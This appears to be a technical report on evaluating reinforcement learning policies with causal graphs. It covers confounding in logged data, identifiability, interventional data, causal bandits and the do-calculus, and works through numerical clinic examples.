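# Evaluating reinforcement learning policies from interventional data with a known causal graph

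## What is policy evaluation, and what does a causal graph add to it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act well from the rewards its actions bring. The agent may be a program, a robot or a clinic's treatment protocol. At each decision, it observes facts about its situation, called the context, then takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each context. It can be deterministic (give the drug to everyone under sixty) or random (toss a coin), so it is usually written π(x | s), the probability of action x in context s. Policy evaluation is the task of finding out how good a given policy π is, as measured by its policy value E_π[Y], the expected reward Y if π chose the actions.

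Evaluating a policy is hard when nobody has used it yet and there are good reasons not to try it. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that the difficulty may not be obvious, since we can score an image classifier on a validation dataset and test a video game policy by letting it play. A trial of a new dosing rule, however, may be impractical or unethical, which is the reason *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) gives for wanting another way to evaluate policies.

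People usually have a log of past decisions instead, with the context, action and reward for each. Off-policy evaluation uses this log, produced by the behavior policy, to estimate the value of another policy, called the target policy. In the simplest form, the contextual bandit, each record holds a single decision and its reward.

An obvious method is to average the rewards from the records in which the behavior policy happened to do what the target policy would have done. This works if the recorded actions and rewards have no common cause, but they often do. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, give the example of visits to the doctor. People who have just seen a doctor are ill more often than other people, but sending someone to a doctor does not make them ill. In another example, a hockey player's health affects both whether the player shoots and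 whether the shot goes in. The player knows about an injury, but a coach who learns by watching may not. Health is then a hidden confounder for the coach, meaning an unobserved common cause of two observed variables, here the action and the reward, while for the player it is part of the context. Whether a log is confounded therefore depends on which variables the person learning from it can observe.

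### Structural causal models

To tell apart what happened and what would happen under a new policy, one needs a description of the environment that covers both. The standard one is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed and on which Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, build their whole account of the field. It has four parts:

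- a set of observed variables, such as treatment and recovery;
- a set of unobserved inputs, which stand for everything outside the model that still makes a difference;
- one function for each observed variable, which computes its value from other observed variables and some of the unobserved inputs;
- a probability distribution over the unobserved inputs.

The model generates a record by drawing values for its unobserved inputs and then evaluating its functions in order. Without intervention, the records follow the observational distribution P(V), where V is the set of all observed variables.

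An intervention, written do(x), changes one line of the program. It deletes the function that normally sets X and puts the constant x in its place. Every other function stays as it was, and so does the distribution over the unobserved inputs. The records that the altered program produces follow an interventional distribution. Putting a policy into effect is the same operation with a rule in place of the constant: π replaces whatever used to choose the action. The one restriction is that π may depend only on variables that the action does not affect, since the agent must know them before it acts. For a single decision the policy value is then a weighted average:

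E_π[Y] = Σ_s P(s) Σ_x π(x | s) · E[Y | s, do(x)]

The evaluator knows π and can estimate P(s) by counting. The last factor, the expected reward in context s when an intervention sets the action to x, is harder to estimate. The log contains a similar-looking quantity, E[Y | s, x], which is the average reward in records with context s and action x. Using this average in place of the last factor is the basic mistake in off-policy evaluation, and it can cause a large error.

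### The clinic

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a clinic for a chronic disease. Doctors choose between two treatments, X = 0 and X = 1, and Y = 1 means that the patient recovers. The only unobserved input is the patient's age U, rescaled so that it is uniform between 0 and 1. The doctors know it, but privacy rules keep it out of the records. The example has one free parameter, the harm that treatment 1 does relative to treatment 0. With that parameter at 0.1, the two functions are:

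X = 1 if U < 0.8, and 0 otherwise

Y = 1 if U < 0.4 − 0.1X, and 0 otherwise

In words, the doctors give treatment 1 to everyone except the oldest fifth. Treatment 0 cures everyone younger than 0.4, and treatment 1 cures everyone younger than 0.3. The patients fall into four age bands:

| Age U | Share of patients | Doctors give | Recovers on treatment 1? | Recovers on treatment 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
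| 0 to 0.3 | 30% | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 10% | 1 | no | yes |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 40% | 1 | no | no |
| 0.8 to 1 | 20% | 0 | no | no |

Treatment 0 is plainly better. It cures everyone whom treatment 1 cures, and a further tenth of the patients.

Now take the position of an analyst who has only the records. Of every hundred patients, 80 received treatment 1 and 30 of those recovered, a rate of 30/80 = 0.375. The other 20 received treatment 0 and none of them recovered. On this evidence treatment 1 looks far superior. But if the clinic gave treatment 1 to everybody, 30 in a hundred would recover, and if it gave treatment 0 to everybody, 40 would. The recovery rates under intervention are 0.3 and 0.4. The records put treatment 1 ahead by 37.5 percentage points when it is really behind by 10. (Anyone who checks this against the original should go by the two equations, because the printed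 derivation has an inequality sign the wrong way round.)

A bigger sample would not help, since a million records would give the same 0.375 and 0. The usual statistical correction, inverse probability weighting, would not help either. It weights each record by the target policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the behavior policy's probability of taking it. For the policy "always treatment 0", it gives zero weight to everyone on treatment 1 and scales up the weight of everyone on treatment 0. The people on treatment 0 are the oldest fifth, so the estimate is 0, while the true value is 0.4.

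The clinic also shows that a policy can give each treatment as often as the doctors do and still have a different recovery rate. The value of any policy that ignores age is 0.4 − 0.1π(1), where π(1) is the probability of treatment 1. A biased coin that gives treatment 1 to 80% of patients, as the doctors do, therefore has a value of 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.32, while the doctors' recovery rate is 0.30. The coin does better because the doctors reserve the better treatment for the oldest fifth, none of whom it can cure, while the coin gives it to some of the patients aged between 0.3 and 0.4, whom only that treatment cures. Bareinboim and colleagues make a similar comparison with different constants, and there the copy does worse than the doctors. Whether the copy does better or worse depends on how well the people who produced the data used what they alone knew.

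### What the graph leaves out

Someone who knows the equations can evaluate a policy by arithmetic. In practice, people who need to evaluate a policy don't have the equations, but they sometimes know which variables directly affect which. A causal graph records this rougher knowledge. It has a node for each observed variable. An arrow runs from V to W when V is an input to W's function. A two-headed arrow joins V and W when their functions share an unobserved input, or when their unobserved inputs are correlated. The clinic's graph has two nodes and two arrows: X → Y, because treatment affects recovery, and X ↔ Y, because age affects both.

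The graph contains no numbers. An arrow from V to W means only that W may depend on V. It doesn't specify whether there is an effect, how strong it is, or whether it is positive or negative. The assumptions are in the missing arrows, as Bareinboim and colleagues note in a footnote. A missing arrow means that one variable is not an input to the other's function, and a missing two-headed arrow means that the two share no hidden cause. A graph with every possible arrow therefore encodes almost no assumptions, although people new to these graphs tend to think that each arrow adds one.

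The clinic's graph is close to that extreme. It excludes only an arrow from recovery back to the earlier treatment, which is a safe assumption but of little use. If the analyst deletes the two-headed arrow, the graph becomes far more informative. Only the treatment's own effect can then link treatment and recovery, so E[Y | do(x)] = E[Y | x], and the analyst can read the policy values directly from the records as 0.375 and 0. Standard off-policy evaluation methods rely on the same assumption, called "no unmeasured confounder", usually without drawing a graph. Drawing the graph doesn't make the assumption true, but it lets a doctor who knows how the clinic works see the assumption and object to it.

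Graphs with more variables also have consequences that one can check against data. The tool for finding them is d-separation, which builds on three small patterns:

- Chain, X → W → Y: X and Y are associated through W, and holding W fixed removes the association.
- Fork, X ← Z → Y: X and Y are associated because Z causes both, and holding Z fixed removes the association.
- Collider, X → C ← Y: X and Y are not associated through C, but holding C fixed, or holding fixed something that C affects, creates an association.

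A path between two variables may run along the arrows or against them. A set of variables blocks the path if it contains the middle node of a chain or fork on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor anything downstream of it. If the set blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given the set in every distribution that the graph allows. Otherwise, X and Y are dependent given the set in at least one of those distributions.

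Bareinboim and colleagues give a refined version of the bandit graph, in which a recorded variable Z causes both action and reward (X ← Z → Y) and the action affects the reward only through a recorded intermediate W (X → W → Y). Holding Z and W fixed blocks both paths, so if the graph is right, treatment gives no further information about recovery among patients with the same Z and the same W. If it does, the graph is missing an arrow. If it doesn't, the graph could still be wrong, because other graphs can imply the same independence. The clinic's two-node graph implies no independence, so no set of records could count against it.

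### When the graph and the data fix the answer

One use of a causal graph is to judge whether the available data are enough to determine a policy's value. This property is called identifiability. A policy's value is identifiable from a graph and an observational distribution if every structural causal model with that graph and distribution gives the same value. If two such models give different values, we cannot tell from the data which is right. *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) states the working method for proving that a quantity is not identifiable, which is to find two models with the same graph and the same data but different answers.

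Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee point out that flipping the sign in the clinic's recovery function, so that patients recover when U < 0.4 + 0.1X, would make treatment 1 the better one without changing the graph. This proves that the graph alone does not determine the best treatment. However, an analyst who also had the records could rule out the flipped clinic, because its recovery rate on treatment 1 would be 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, not the recorded 0.375. The example therefore does not prove that the graph and the records together fail to determine the best treatment.

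But a different clinic could produce the same records. Suppose that treatment 1 still cures everyone younger than 0.3, but treatment 0 cures nobody. The graph and the doctors' rule are unchanged. As before, 30 of the 80 patients on treatment 1 recover and none of the 20 on treatment 0 do, and every record is the same. Yet "always treatment 0" has a value of 0.4 in the original clinic and 0 in this one. The value is therefore not identifiable, and no estimator can solve the problem, because it would receive identical input from two clinics that call for opposite decisions.

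Recording age would not solve the analyst's problem in this clinic, because no age band in the table contains patients on both treatments. In general, when the records include every common cause of action and reward, one can compare treatments among similar patients within each group and then average over the groups. Here, nobody younger than 0.8 ever received treatment 0, so there is nothing to compare. This is a failure of positivity, the requirement that every relevant combination of values has a probability above zero in the data. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) states the version that matters most in practice: wherever the target policy might take an action, the behavior policy must have had some chance of taking it too.

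Positivity belongs in the definition of identifiability itself, as Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem*, argue with a neat counterexample. One hidden coin sets two actions, so the data contain only cases where both are on or both are off. What would happen with one off and the other on? From the graph alone, the standard algorithm reports that the effect is identifiable and returns a formula. But the formula conditions on an event that never occurs, and Kivva and colleagues construct two models that agree on all the data and disagree about the effect. By their equations the probability that both outcomes are 0 is 2/9 in one model and 5/18 in the other. (They print 4/9 and 5/9, which leaves out a factor of one half for a second hidden coin, the one behind the outcomes. The disagreement is real either way.)

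The strict form of the requirement, that every combination of all observed variables has positive probability, is not always necessary. The clinic violates it because no patient on treatment 0 recovers. The clinic does satisfy a relaxed form, which requires only that each action has positive probability given its observed direct causes. Age is unrecorded, so treatment has no observed direct causes, and the two treatments have probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Even if the clinic satisfied the strict form, its records would not determine the value of "always treatment 0". If every patient in both versions had a 1% chance that the outcome flips, all four combinations of treatment and recovery would appear in the records. The two versions would still produce identical records, but "always treatment 0" would be worth 0.402 in one and 0.01 in the other.

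The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the order of work as an algorithm. It first checks that the graph supports the intended method, then confirms that the interventional quantity is computable from the data, and only then fits models and computes values. A general tool for the second step is the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x) as expressions that can be computed from the data. This step is easy to skip because an estimator still returns a number when the value is unidentifiable, as it did earlier when it returned 0 for the better treatment.

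### Three kinds of interventional data

When observational data are not enough, the remedy is usually an experiment. Ordinary identifiability requires agreement among all models that match the observational distribution. General identifiability, or g-identifiability, extends this to require agreement among all models that match whichever observational and interventional distributions are available. However, "interventional data" can mean three quite different things, and a method that is sound for one can be useless for another.

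The most direct kind of interventional data comes from experiments on the agent's own action. If the clinic assigned treatments by coin toss, age would no longer influence who gets which treatment, and the recovery rates in the two groups would come out near the correct values of 0.3 and 0.4. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that when a known policy sets the actions using only recorded context, no unmeasured confounding remains between action and reward, even if the doctors' old records were heavily confounded. However, the data may not cover every action. If the clinic required treatment 1 for everyone, its data would still be interventional, and one could learn from it that treatment 1 is worth 0.3 but nothing about treatment 0.

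Sometimes an experimenter cannot set the action but can set a variable that influences it. Randomizing that variable instead is called a surrogate experiment. Bareinboim and Pearl's example is the effect of cholesterol on heart disease, where an experimenter can randomize diet but cannot fix a person's cholesterol level. Cholesterol itself is not randomized, so among people on the same diet it still varies for other reasons, some of which may also affect the heart. Randomizing diet is enough to recover the effect if hidden causes connect diet with cholesterol and diet with heart disease, but not if a hidden cause connects cholesterol directly with heart disease. The data have the same format in both cases, so the graph is needed to tell them apart.

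The third kind of data comes from an experiment that tested the action of interest in a different population from the target one. Using such data requires transportability, which Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define as a license to transfer causal effects from experimental studies to a new population where only observation is possible. The problem is common in medicine. *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* notes that eligibility criteria for trials are often so strict that a substantial portion of the patients seen in a clinic could not have taken part.

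The age bands show how much this can matter. Suppose another hospital runs a flawless randomized trial of the two treatments, but enrolls only patients younger than 0.5. The recovery rates will be 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 on treatment 1 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 on treatment 0. The ranking is correct, but both values are twice what the clinic would see. If the hospital enrolls only patients older than 0.5, nobody recovers on either treatment, so the choice appears to make no difference. Neither error comes from hidden confounding, and randomizing more carefully would not reduce either one. The clinic needs to know how its own patients differ from the trial's. Pearl and Bareinboim extend the causal graph with marks that show where the two populations may differ.

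The kinds can also occur together, as when a hospital abroad randomizes diet and a clinic at home wants to know about cholesterol. *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2016) treats the general task of combining datasets from different populations, regimes and sampling methods. The analyst has to deal with each difficulty separately, because randomizing diet abroad does not make the patients there resemble those at home.

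## If the agent's own actions were randomized, is the graph still needed?

The graph isn't needed to evaluate other policies if a known policy chose the logged actions partly at random and the log contains everything its choices depended on. An analyst can then compute the value of any policy that uses the recorded context and keeps to the actions tried. The graph is still useful for predicting the effect of an action that nobody took, or for deciding which variables to act on.

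### Using one policy's data to evaluate another

The condition that makes this possible is no unobserved confounding. Bareinboim and colleagues define it in two parts:

- Every observed direct cause of an action is in the history available at that point, which consists of the context so far and any earlier actions.
- The unobserved inputs to the action are independent of the unobserved inputs to every other variable.

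The doctors' records fail the second part because of the patients' age. By the lemma of Bareinboim and colleagues, both parts hold once the clinic sets treatments by a policy whose inputs are all recorded, because the doctors' rule and its hidden inputs no longer affect treatment.

Within each context, the patients on treatment 1 are then a random sample of all the patients in that context. So E[Y | s, x], which the analyst can read from the log, equals E[Y | s, do(x)], which the analyst wants. Inverse probability weighting turns this into a policy value. If b(x | s) is the behavior policy's probability of action x in context s, then

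E_π[Y] = Σ_{s,x} P(s, x) · E[Y | s, x] · π(x | s) / b(x | s)

Since P(s, x) = P(s) · b(x | s), the b's cancel, leaving the target policy's value. To estimate it, one multiplies each recorded reward by π/b and takes the average.

Suppose the clinic assigns treatment 1 with a biased coin, with probability 0.8. Of every hundred patients, 80 get treatment 1 and 24 of them recover, while 20 get treatment 0 and 8 of them recover. What would a fair coin achieve? The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for treatment 1 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for treatment 0, so the estimate is

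(24 × 0.625 + 8 × 2.5) / 100 = 0.35

This is correct, since the clinic's equations give 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. For "always treatment 0", the weights are 0 and 5, and the estimate is 8 × 5/100 = 0.4, which is also correct. The same calculation on the doctors' records gave 0, although the doctors used the two treatments in the same proportions as the coin.

Dynamic programming reaches the same values without weights. It averages the rewards for each combination of context and action, and then combines the averages according to the target policy. For the fair coin this is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35. The method is more interesting when there are several decisions, because it works backward from the last one. With two decisions, where S₁ and S₂ are the patient's condition before each treatment, the steps are:

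Q₂(s₁, x₁, s₂, x₂) = E[Y | s₁, x₁, s₂, x₂]

Q₁(s₁, x₁) = Σ_{s₂} P(s₂ | s₁, x₁) Σ_{x₂} π₂(x₂ | s₂) · Q₂(s₁, x₁, s₂, x₂)

E_π[Y] = Σ_{s₁} P(s₁) Σ_{x₁} π₁(x₁ | s₁) · Q₁(s₁, x₁)

Bareinboim and colleagues work through an example in which every variable is 0 or 1 and the policy under evaluation gives treatment 0 first and treatment 1 second. Only four of the averages matter:

| First condition | Second condition | Chance of that second condition after treatment 0 | Average reward after treatments 0 and 1 |
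|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.9846 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.7851 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.7851 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.550 | 0.2149 |

For patients who start in condition 0, the expected reward is 0.475 × 0.9846 + 0.525 × 0.7851 = 0.880. For those who start in condition 1, it is 0.450 × 0.7851 + 0.550 × 0.2149 = 0.472. The two starting conditions are equally common, so the policy's value is about 0.676, which matches the value computed directly from the example's equations.

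Inverse probability weighting gives the same number because the two formulas are algebraically equivalent, but with limited data, large weights make the estimate noisy. Each record's weight is the product of its weights for the two decisions. In this example, the behavior policy gives treatment 0 to only about one in twenty patients who start in condition 1, so some of the records that match the target policy get a weight of about 42.

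### Why online learning is already causal

Schulte and Poupart use this kind of reasoning to argue that online reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from its own actions, does not need a causal model to evaluate policies. Such an agent chooses its actions based on its observations and learns from those same observations, so it has observed every cause of its actions. When every direct cause of an action a is held fixed, the probability of an outcome Y is the same whether the action is observed or set. Given the agent's observations o, this means P(Y | o, a) = P(Y | o, do(a)).

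The last step is a theorem about causal graphs, which Schulte and Poupart extend from single rewards to the long-run value of a policy. The theorem holds for any graph in which the learner has observed all the direct causes of the action, so the learner doesn't have to know the graph.

In *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, the published version of the argument, Schulte and Poupart (2025) reduce it to one test, which is whether the learner could have carried out the policy that produced the data. Online exploration passes this test, and so does on-policy learning, where the policy under evaluation is the one that produced the data. They expect causal reasoning to help where the test fails, and name two common cases, offline learning from a log that lacks part of the state and imitation of a demonstrator who sees more than the imitator does. For example, a driver may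 brake because the tail lights ahead come on, while a car that learns from drone footage has only the positions of the vehicles.

Their hockey example shows how large the error can be. The player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and scores only if the opposing goalie is not healthy. Half of all players and half of all goalies are healthy. A coach who cannot see the players' health finds that half of the shots from close range go in. But if the coach orders every player near the goal to shoot, half of them will be unfit to score, and the success rate will fall to a quarter.

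Schulte and Poupart make one exception even for online learning, for questions about a particular past outcome, such as "I passed and we failed to score, so would a shot have gone in?" The failure is evidence about hidden conditions such as the goalie's health, and answering the question requires a model of how those conditions affect the outcome. Choosing a policy for the future does not usually require answering such questions.

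I find nothing wrong with the theorem.

The weak point in practice is the assumption that the learner has observed every cause of the actions, because the log may omit variables that the policy used. Suppose the clinic's software assigns treatments at random, but gives treatment 1 with probability 0.9 to patients younger than 0.5 and with probability 0.1 to older ones. The log omits age for privacy reasons. Of every hundred patients, 50 get treatment 1 and 27 of them recover, while 50 get treatment 0 and 4 of them recover. The log therefore shows recovery rates of 0.54 for treatment 1 and 0.08 for treatment 0, while the true values are 0.3 and 0.4, so the ranking is reversed even though the software randomized every treatment.

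The clinic can correct this without revealing anyone's age if the software stores the probability with which it chose each treatment. The 27 recoveries on treatment 1 all came from younger patients, so each gets a weight of 1/0.9, giving 27/0.9 = 30 per hundred. The 4 recoveries on treatment 0 each get a weight of 1/0.1, giving 40 per hundred. Both values are now correct. The correction fails if the clinic uses the overall frequency of each treatment, one half, instead of the probability that applied to each patient.

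A graph can also help decide what an online learner should track. Standard algorithms assume the Markov property, which means that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. *Integrating Causal DAGs in Deep RL* (Xu, Maasch and Gan) gives a procedure that takes a known graph of how the recorded variables affect one another over time and builds the smallest state that provably has this property.

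### Learning about several actions from one experiment

Experiments can be expensive. Bareinboim and colleagues cite a median cost of $41,117 per patient for trials of drugs that US regulators approved in 2015 and 2016. If there are many possible actions, testing each one separately may cost too much, and a graph can greatly reduce the expense.

*Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) gives the example of a farmer whose crop depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture. Each can be high or low, and the farmer can control at most one of them each season, so there are six possible interventions. In 60 seasons, a farmer who ignores the graph can try each intervention ten times. But suppose the three variables don't affect one another and share no hidden causes with one another or with the crop. Then a season that happens to be wet is as informative about irrigation as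 a season in which the farmer irrigates. If each variable is high in half of all seasons, a farmer who only watches for 60 seasons gets 30 observations for each of the six interventions, because every season counts for three of them.

This depends on the arrows missing from the graph. If warm weather also dried out the soil, comparing wet and dry seasons would partly mean comparing cool and warm ones.

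Observation provides little data on conditions that rarely occur, so the algorithm that Lattimore and colleagues propose spends half of its T rounds observing and divides the other half among the interventions whose conditions seldom arose. They measure its performance by simple regret, the expected gap in value between the best action and the one the algorithm finally recommends. With N binary causes, the regret is at most of order √(m/T), up to a logarithmic factor. Here m measures how many of the causes are badly unbalanced. It is the smallest τ ≥ 2 such that at most τ of the causes have a value with probability below 1/τ. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do better than order √(m/T), and algorithms that ignore the graph can do no better than order √(N/T).

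With 50 causes that are each high half of the time, m is 2, and the guarantee improves by a factor of √(50/2) = 5, ignoring constants and logarithms. If every cause is stuck at one value unless someone intervenes, m is 50 and the advantage disappears. In the paper's simulations, the causal algorithm did worse than a standard one when m was large, because the standard algorithm concentrates its trials on actions that are doing well and the causal algorithm does not.

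For other graphs, experiments may reveal more than observation. Suppose each variable in a chain copies the one before it, and the first is always 0 unless an experiment changes it. Observation then reveals nothing about what happens when a variable is 1. Setting the first variable to 1 sets all the others to 1 as well, so it reveals the reward of setting any variable in the chain to 1. Lattimore and colleagues have a second algorithm, for general graphs, which reweights each record by how likely each intervention was to produce the recorded values of the reward's direct causes. Inverse probability weighting uses the same idea, but this algorithm must know those probabilities in advance for every intervention, which is a strong requirement.

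*Causal Bandits for Linear Structural Equation Models* (Varıcı, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2022) avoids that requirement by assuming that all effects are linear. Each of N variables has a normal mechanism and an altered one, so there are 2^N possible interventions. The paper's bound on cumulative regret, the total reward lost while learning, grows as d^(L+1/2) · √(NT), where d is the largest number of connections at any variable and L is the length of the longest causal path. A method that treats all the interventions as unrelated has a factor of √(2^N) in its bound instead. The paper's bound is much smaller for shallow graphs but may be no smaller for deep ones. With 20 variables, d = 3 and L = 6, d^(L+1/2) alone is about 1,260, compared with √(2^20) = 1,024 for the method that ignores the graph.

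These savings come from knowing the graph. *Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph Structure* (2021) considers a learner that must discover the graph over n variables with K values each. Unless one assumes a minimum strength for direct effects, the best possible worst-case regret is of order √(nKT), the same as for nK unrelated actions.

### Choosing where to intervene

So far, the agent has known which variable it would set. Often it can choose, and setting every variable it can control may be a mistake.

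Another hypothetical clinic has two equally common types of patient and two drugs, each of which cures only one type. Doctors can identify a patient's type by examination, but the records omit it. Management can set a guideline under which doctors either prescribe according to the examination or give everyone drug A. It can also set the treatment directly. The graph is guideline → treatment → recovery, with a two-headed arrow between treatment and recovery.

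If the management sets the guideline to "prescribe according to the examination" and leaves the treatment alone, everyone recovers. If it sets the treatment, half of the patients recover, whichever drug it picks. Half also recover if it sets both, because the order about treatment overrides the guideline. A flawless randomized trial of the two drugs would find the correct value of 0.5 for each, but it would not show that the clinic could double its recovery rate by setting only the guideline.

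Lee and Bareinboim (2018) study the general problem in *Structural Causal Bandits* and show that an agent may never find the best policy if it ignores the graph and always intervenes on all the variables at once. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that more data does not help. The agent could instead try every subset of the variables, but the number of subsets doubles with each new variable.

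The graph can rule out many of them. A set of variables is worth trying only if it is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it always gives the same reward, and possibly optimal, meaning that it beats every other set in at least one model with this graph. In the clinic, setting both variables is not minimal, since the guideline has no effect once the treatment is fixed. Doing nothing is minimal, but it can't beat setting the better guideline. Nothing hidden connects the guideline with recovery, so doing nothing gives an average of the results under the two guidelines. That leaves setting the guideline alone or the treatment alone. Each variable has two values, so the management has four interventions to compare instead of nine.

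If there are no hidden confounders and the agent can set every variable, only one set remains, which contains all the direct causes of the reward. Hidden confounding makes the choice difficult. *Structural Causal Bandits* includes an algorithm that lists the remaining sets efficiently, and standard bandit algorithms find the best action sooner when they search only those sets. A follow-up, *Structural Causal Bandits with Nonmanipulable Variables*, covers variables that nobody can set directly, such as obesity, though one can try to reduce how much soda people drink.

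Recent work relaxes other assumptions. *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (2025) lets the action depend on what the agent observes, which can change the best variable to control. In the two-drug clinic, if the records included the patient's type, a policy that chose the drug by type would do as well as the good guideline. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) allows several rewards and gives a simple test for whether a set of variables is minimal. Each variable must affect at least one reward along a path that avoids the rest of the set. *Structural Causal Bandits under Markov Equivalence* (Park, Arditi and colleagues) extends the method to cases where the agent knows only a class of graphs that imply the same independences.

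*Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) tests this on a simulated computer network under attack. At each step the defender can inspect a machine, start a decoy, remove malware or restore the machine. The defender's program searches through possible future sequences of moves and uses the graph to skip interventions that cannot be optimal, which shrinks the search tree by 90 to 95%. In 100-step runs against an attacker that heads straight for its target, 30 seconds of search per move gave an average reward of −13.3 with this pruning and −29.5 without it (closer to zero is better). A leading competing method scored −13.7 but needed 2,000 minutes of training.

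The relevant comparison is between results with and without pruning. The gap is large, although each figure comes from only three random seeds. But the defender may not have needed a causal graph to achieve it. Hammar and colleagues could not compute exactly which sets survive pruning, so they used an approximation. It excluded moves such as starting a decoy that is already running and taking defensive measures on machines that are probably not compromised. A network engineer could have ruled out these moves without a graph.

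## How does the do-calculus turn a policy's value into a formula?

Pearl published the do-calculus in 1995. An analyst applies its three rules to rewrite a policy's value step by step until no do(x) is left. Each rule equates two expressions if the causal graph, with certain arrows removed, passes a d-separation test. The rules require the graph but none of the environment's equations.

### The three rules

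The tests involve two ways of cutting the graph. Removing the arrows into X deletes every arrow that has a head at X, including two-headed ones. The resulting graph describes a world in which someone sets X from outside. Removing the arrows out of X deletes the single-headed arrows that start at X but leaves its two-headed arrows in place. Any open path that remains between X and Y then comes from something other than the effect of X.

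The two-drug clinic can illustrate each rule. Its graph is guideline → treatment → recovery, with a two-headed arrow between treatment and recovery to represent the patient's unrecorded type. In the rules, X, Y, Z and W stand for any disjoint sets of variables, and X and W may be empty.

Rule 1 drops an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

The rule holds if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X, which represents the world after the intervention. In the clinic, this gives P(recovery | do(treatment), guideline) = P(recovery | do(treatment)). The equation would be false without the do, because all patients who got drug A under the guideline "prescribe according to the examination" recovered, but only half of those who got it under "everyone gets drug A" did.

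Rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

We can replace do(z) with z if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph with the arrows into X and out of Z removed. In the clinic, P(recovery | do(guideline)) = P(recovery | guideline), so comparing past periods with different guidelines is as good as an experiment on guidelines. The exchange fails for treatment because the two-headed arrow between treatment and recovery remains after the arrows out of treatment are removed.

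Rule 3 drops an action:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

By the third rule of the do-calculus, P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X or Z. However, the arrows into a variable in Z stay if it is an ancestor of a variable in W once the arrows into X are removed. In the clinic, P(recovery | do(treatment), do(guideline)) = P(recovery | do(treatment)), so if the management sets the treatment, also setting the guideline doesn't change the probability of recovery.

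The exception is that the analyst must leave in place the arrows into any member of Z that affects something in W. Suppose a drug has no effect on recovery but gives everyone who takes it a rash, and doctors give it only to fit patients, who make up half of all patients. Fit patients recover 80% of the time and the others 20%. In the records, 80% of patients with a rash recover, because the rash is a sign of fitness. If the clinic gives everyone the drug, everyone has a rash and 50% recover. So P(recovery | do(drug), rash) differs from P(recovery | rash). An analyst who cut the arrows into the drug would find it d-separated from recovery and wrongly conclude that the two are equal.

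### From policies to fixed actions

All three rules are about do(x), which gives everyone the same action, but most interesting policies treat different patients differently. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (originally from 2006), explain why this is less of an obstacle than it seems. The evaluator knows the policy in advance, and so knows which treatment will follow any given set of test results. The evaluator can therefore consider each possible set of results separately, with the action fixed in each case.

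For a single decision, this gives the distribution of the reward under the policy as

P_π(y) = Σ_{s,x} P(y, s | do(x)) · π(x | s)

and the policy value E_π[Y] is the mean of that distribution. Many papers write the first factor as P_x(y, s). The formula takes three steps:

1. Redraw the graph for the policy. Delete the arrows into the action, and draw an arrow to it from each variable that the policy consults.
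2. Keep only the reward and its ancestors in the redrawn graph, which are the variables with a directed path to the reward. The others cannot influence it, and their probabilities sum to one. S is the set of recorded ancestors other than the action.
3. Write the joint distribution of what is left as a product with one factor per variable, averaged over the hidden inputs. The action's factor is π(x | s). It involves no hidden input, so it can move outside the average, and what stays inside is P(y, s | do(x)).

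With several actions, the formula has one factor π for each action that is an ancestor of the reward. If S contains only variables that come before the action, P(y, s | do(x)) equals P(s) · P(y | s, do(x)), and the formula is the weighted average from the start of this report. But S can also contain variables the action affects, such as the hormone in the front-door example below.

The second step can remove whole actions from the problem. Bareinboim and colleagues work through a case with two actions, each of which follows a test. Hidden causes link each action to the test before it. The first action affects the second test, but the policy under evaluation bases both actions on the first test alone. In the redrawn graph, the first action and the second test therefore have no path to the reward, and the only effect needed is P(y, s₁ | do(x₂)). Two rules finish the job:

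P(y, s₁ | do(x₂)) = P(y | s₁, do(x₂)) · P(s₁ | do(x₂))

= P(y | s₁, do(x₂)) · P(s₁), by Rule 3, since the second action cannot affect the first test

= P(y | s₁, x₂) · P(s₁), by Rule 2, since the paths that remain once the arrows out of the second action are gone all have a collider at the second test

In the example's data, the average reward is 0.9 when the second action differs from the first test result and 0.1 when it matches. A policy that always picks the opposite is therefore worth 0.9, while whoever produced the data, choosing the second action by what amounted to a coin toss, averaged 0.5. (The printed equation for the reward has the first action where the example's tables and calculations have the second.)

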